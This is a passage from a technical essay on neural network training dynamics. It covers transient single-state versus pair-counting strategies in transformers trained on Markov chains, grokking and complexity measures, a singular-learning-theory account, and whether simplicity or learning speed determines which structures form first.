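
### Single-state counts before pair counts

A network can also replace a simple strategy with a complex one and still generalise. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only transformers on Markov chains with two or three states. Every sequence came from a newly drawn chain, so there was no fixed set of chains to memorise.

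The networks first gave every state the same probability. They then predicted the next state from how often each state had occurred, and after a plateau they switched abruptly to counting which state followed which. As the loss dropped for the second time, their predictions moved toward those of pair counting and away from those of single-state counting. On a harder task, in which the next state depends on the previous two, a network with three heads per layer went through four stages, the last of which used triple counts.

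A simplified model suggests why single-state counts come first. At the start of training, the gradient pushes the second layer towards matching, as pair counting requires, but pushes the first layer mainly towards the current position instead of the previous one. While the second layer is still nearly uniform, the two layers together count single states. The gradient clearly pushes the first layer to look one position back only after the second has begun to match. Single-state counting is therefore what the pair-counting circuit does when it is partly formed. However, the simplified model spent little or no time at this stage, so this explanation may not fully account for the transformer's long plateau.

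The early strategy may also slow the later one down. When Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on chains for which single-state counts carry no information, the networks learned pair counting much faster, even as measured on the original kind of chain. Changing the chains could have helped in other ways, but the simplified model supports their interpretation, because on such data the first gradient step no longer strongly favours the current position. Theorists have found other tasks in which a simple partial solution speeds up learning, so an early simple structure may either help or delay later learning.

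Circuit tracing by Gibson and colleagues indicates that the early mechanism dissolves. In their network, the first attention layer initially averages almost evenly over the sequence, and the first MLP turns that average into a prediction. When pair counting begins, the attention layer concentrates on the previous state instead. Adding up the pair counts still gives the single-state counts, so the information isn't lost, but the network no longer makes predictions in the old way.

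Here the simpler solution forms first, but it does not persist once the more complex one develops. This seems less puzzling than the loss of in-context learning because pair counting, the later solution, is also better on new chains. Transient ridge is therefore unusual because the replacement is worse on new tasks, not because a more complex solution replaces a simpler one.

### Grokking as the reverse case

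In grokking, the memorising structure is the transient one. A typical task is addition modulo a prime p, in which the network trains on some of the p² possible sums and must predict the rest. With p = 97 there are 9,409 sums, and a table of the answers to 30% of them takes about 18,600 bits. The table grows with the training set, while the rule for addition stays the same size. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) makes this comparison and describes a late cleanup phase in which training removes the weights used for memorising.

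The network still answers the training sums correctly during cleanup, so its accuracy on them does not show that the structure behind those answers has dissolved. This is the opposite of the salmon example, where an output changed although no mode disappeared.

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured how complexity changes over such runs. Ordinary file compression overestimates a network's complexity, because the weights contain a lot of random detail left over from initialisation and training. They therefore proceeded in two steps:

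1. Simplify the weights as far as possible without changing the training loss by more than a fixed tolerance.
2. Compress the simplified weights and use the file size as the measure of complexity.

In networks trained with suitable regularisation, complexity rose while the network memorised and fell as it began to generalise. Without regularisation, the networks remained complex and never generalised. The file size used to measure complexity is only an upper bound, but the rise and fall appeared at several tolerances, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of one setting.

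Grokking therefore counts against all three claims. The more complex solution comes first, its weights later disappear, and total complexity falls. Before that, complexity does rise, because the network is simpler before it memorises anything. This is consistent with a weaker claim about early training, but it doesn't explain why the simpler of the two working solutions comes second.

### What the free energy account needs to cover grokking

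The main terms of the free energy formula favour learning the rule over memorising from the start. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives the LLC for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. For a typical solution, each distinct working neuron adds (d + p − 1)/2 to the LLC, up to a maximum, where d is the number of inputs and p the number of outputs. The neuron has d + p weights, but one is redundant because doubling the input weights and dividing the output weights by four leaves the neuron's contribution to the output unchanged.

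For addition modulo 11, with 22 inputs and 11 outputs, each neuron adds 16 to the LLC. A solution with 10 distinct neurons would have an LLC of 160, and one with 20 would have an LLC of 320. If their losses are equal, the 10-neuron solution would have the higher posterior probability once there is enough data.

Only the smaller terms of the formula could make memorising preferable. If those terms favour memorising by a constant 250, and its LLC is 30 higher than the rule's, the log-odds for the rule are 30 log n − 250.

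- With 3,000 training examples, the log-odds are about −10, so the posterior favours memorising.
- With 5,000, they are about +6, so the posterior favours the rule.

Neither case produces a delayed switch, because the training set has a fixed size and the preference never changes during the run. Treating training steps as samples doesn't produce one for grokking networks either, because they see the same examples repeatedly.

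The free energy account therefore needs a theory that predicts how long gradient descent takes to reach the simpler region. *A Basin-Selection Perspective* uses the LLC to rank the solutions and treats timing as a separate question about the dynamics of optimisation.

Many grokking runs can be described more simply in terms of weight decay. If the total loss includes the penalty on large weights, the rule can have a lower total loss than memorisation even when both fit the training data. Grokking then has the same form as the disappearance of in-context learning, because in both cases the network quickly reaches one solution and later replaces it with another that has a lower total loss. The difference is that the quick solution memorises in grokking but generalises in the case of in-context learning.

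### Which claim each case damages

| Case | Ordering | Accumulation | Rising complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network with independent modes | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Regression with correlated features | Holds in the two-feature example | Fails | Can fail |
| Single-state counts, then pair counts | Holds | Fails | Holds for the strategies |
| Ridge, then dMMSE | Holds by most measures | Holds in kernel machines, open in transformers | Fails late in training, measured by the LLC |
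| ICL, then CIWL in the character task | Depends on the measure | Fails in the first layer, holds in the second | Not measured |
| Grokking | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Transience most weakens the claim that structure accumulates, since any structure that dissolves is a counterexample. The claim that complexity rises can fail even when no structure replaces another, as it did when normalisation weights collapsed in the regression transformer of Hoogland and colleagues. The only serious dispute is over how transience affects the claim that simpler structures form before complex ones.

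### Simplicity or speed

Transience can be read as confirming that simple structure comes first. Carroll and colleagues interpret the transient ridge solution this way, and the Markov-chain networks also count single states before pairs. Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this order, which is that small initial weights put a network near solutions with few working units. On this reading, the claim would need only one correction, that a network can discard an early structure instead of building on it.

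On the other reading, structures form in order of how quickly they are learned, and simple ones often come first because they are often quick to learn. The deep linear network fits this reading. Its two modes are equally simple, since each has rank one, and the mode of strength 3 forms first only because it is stronger. If we exchange the two strengths, the order reverses. The network as a whole does become more complex when the second mode forms, but this would happen whichever mode came first.

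The same is true in the model of categories by Saxe and colleagues, which uses more realistic data. The network usually learns broad distinctions first because they have larger singular values. But if the narrowest categories differ sharply enough from one another, the distinctions between them have the larger singular values and the network learns those first, so how general a distinction is doesn't determine when the network learns it.

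Experiments that change only how fast a solution is learned are stronger evidence. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head without changing any solution's complexity, the lower threshold in the Markov-chain task moved. Grokking provides a test that regression does not, because the simpler of its two solutions is slower to learn, and the faster, more complex solution appears first.

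This evidence shows that simple structure does not always come first, but simplicity can still matter. A structure with fewer parts may form sooner because fewer weights have to align before any of them is useful. If so, simplicity is a cause of fast learning, and ordering structures by simplicity or by speed of learning gives the same result on most tasks. The two orderings differ only where something else, such as a strong pattern in the data or features already present at initialisation, makes a complex solution quick to learn.

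The claim that simple structure comes first is also easy to defend after the fact, because measures of complexity can disagree. In the character task, in-context learning is simpler than its successor by at least one measure but more complex when judged by the number of layers. Predictions based on growth rates leave less room for choice. The equation for a linear mode uses the mode's strength and initial size to predict when it will form, and Nguyen and Reddy's formula does much the same for a copying head. Nobody has yet derived comparable rates for ridge and dMMSE in a transformer.
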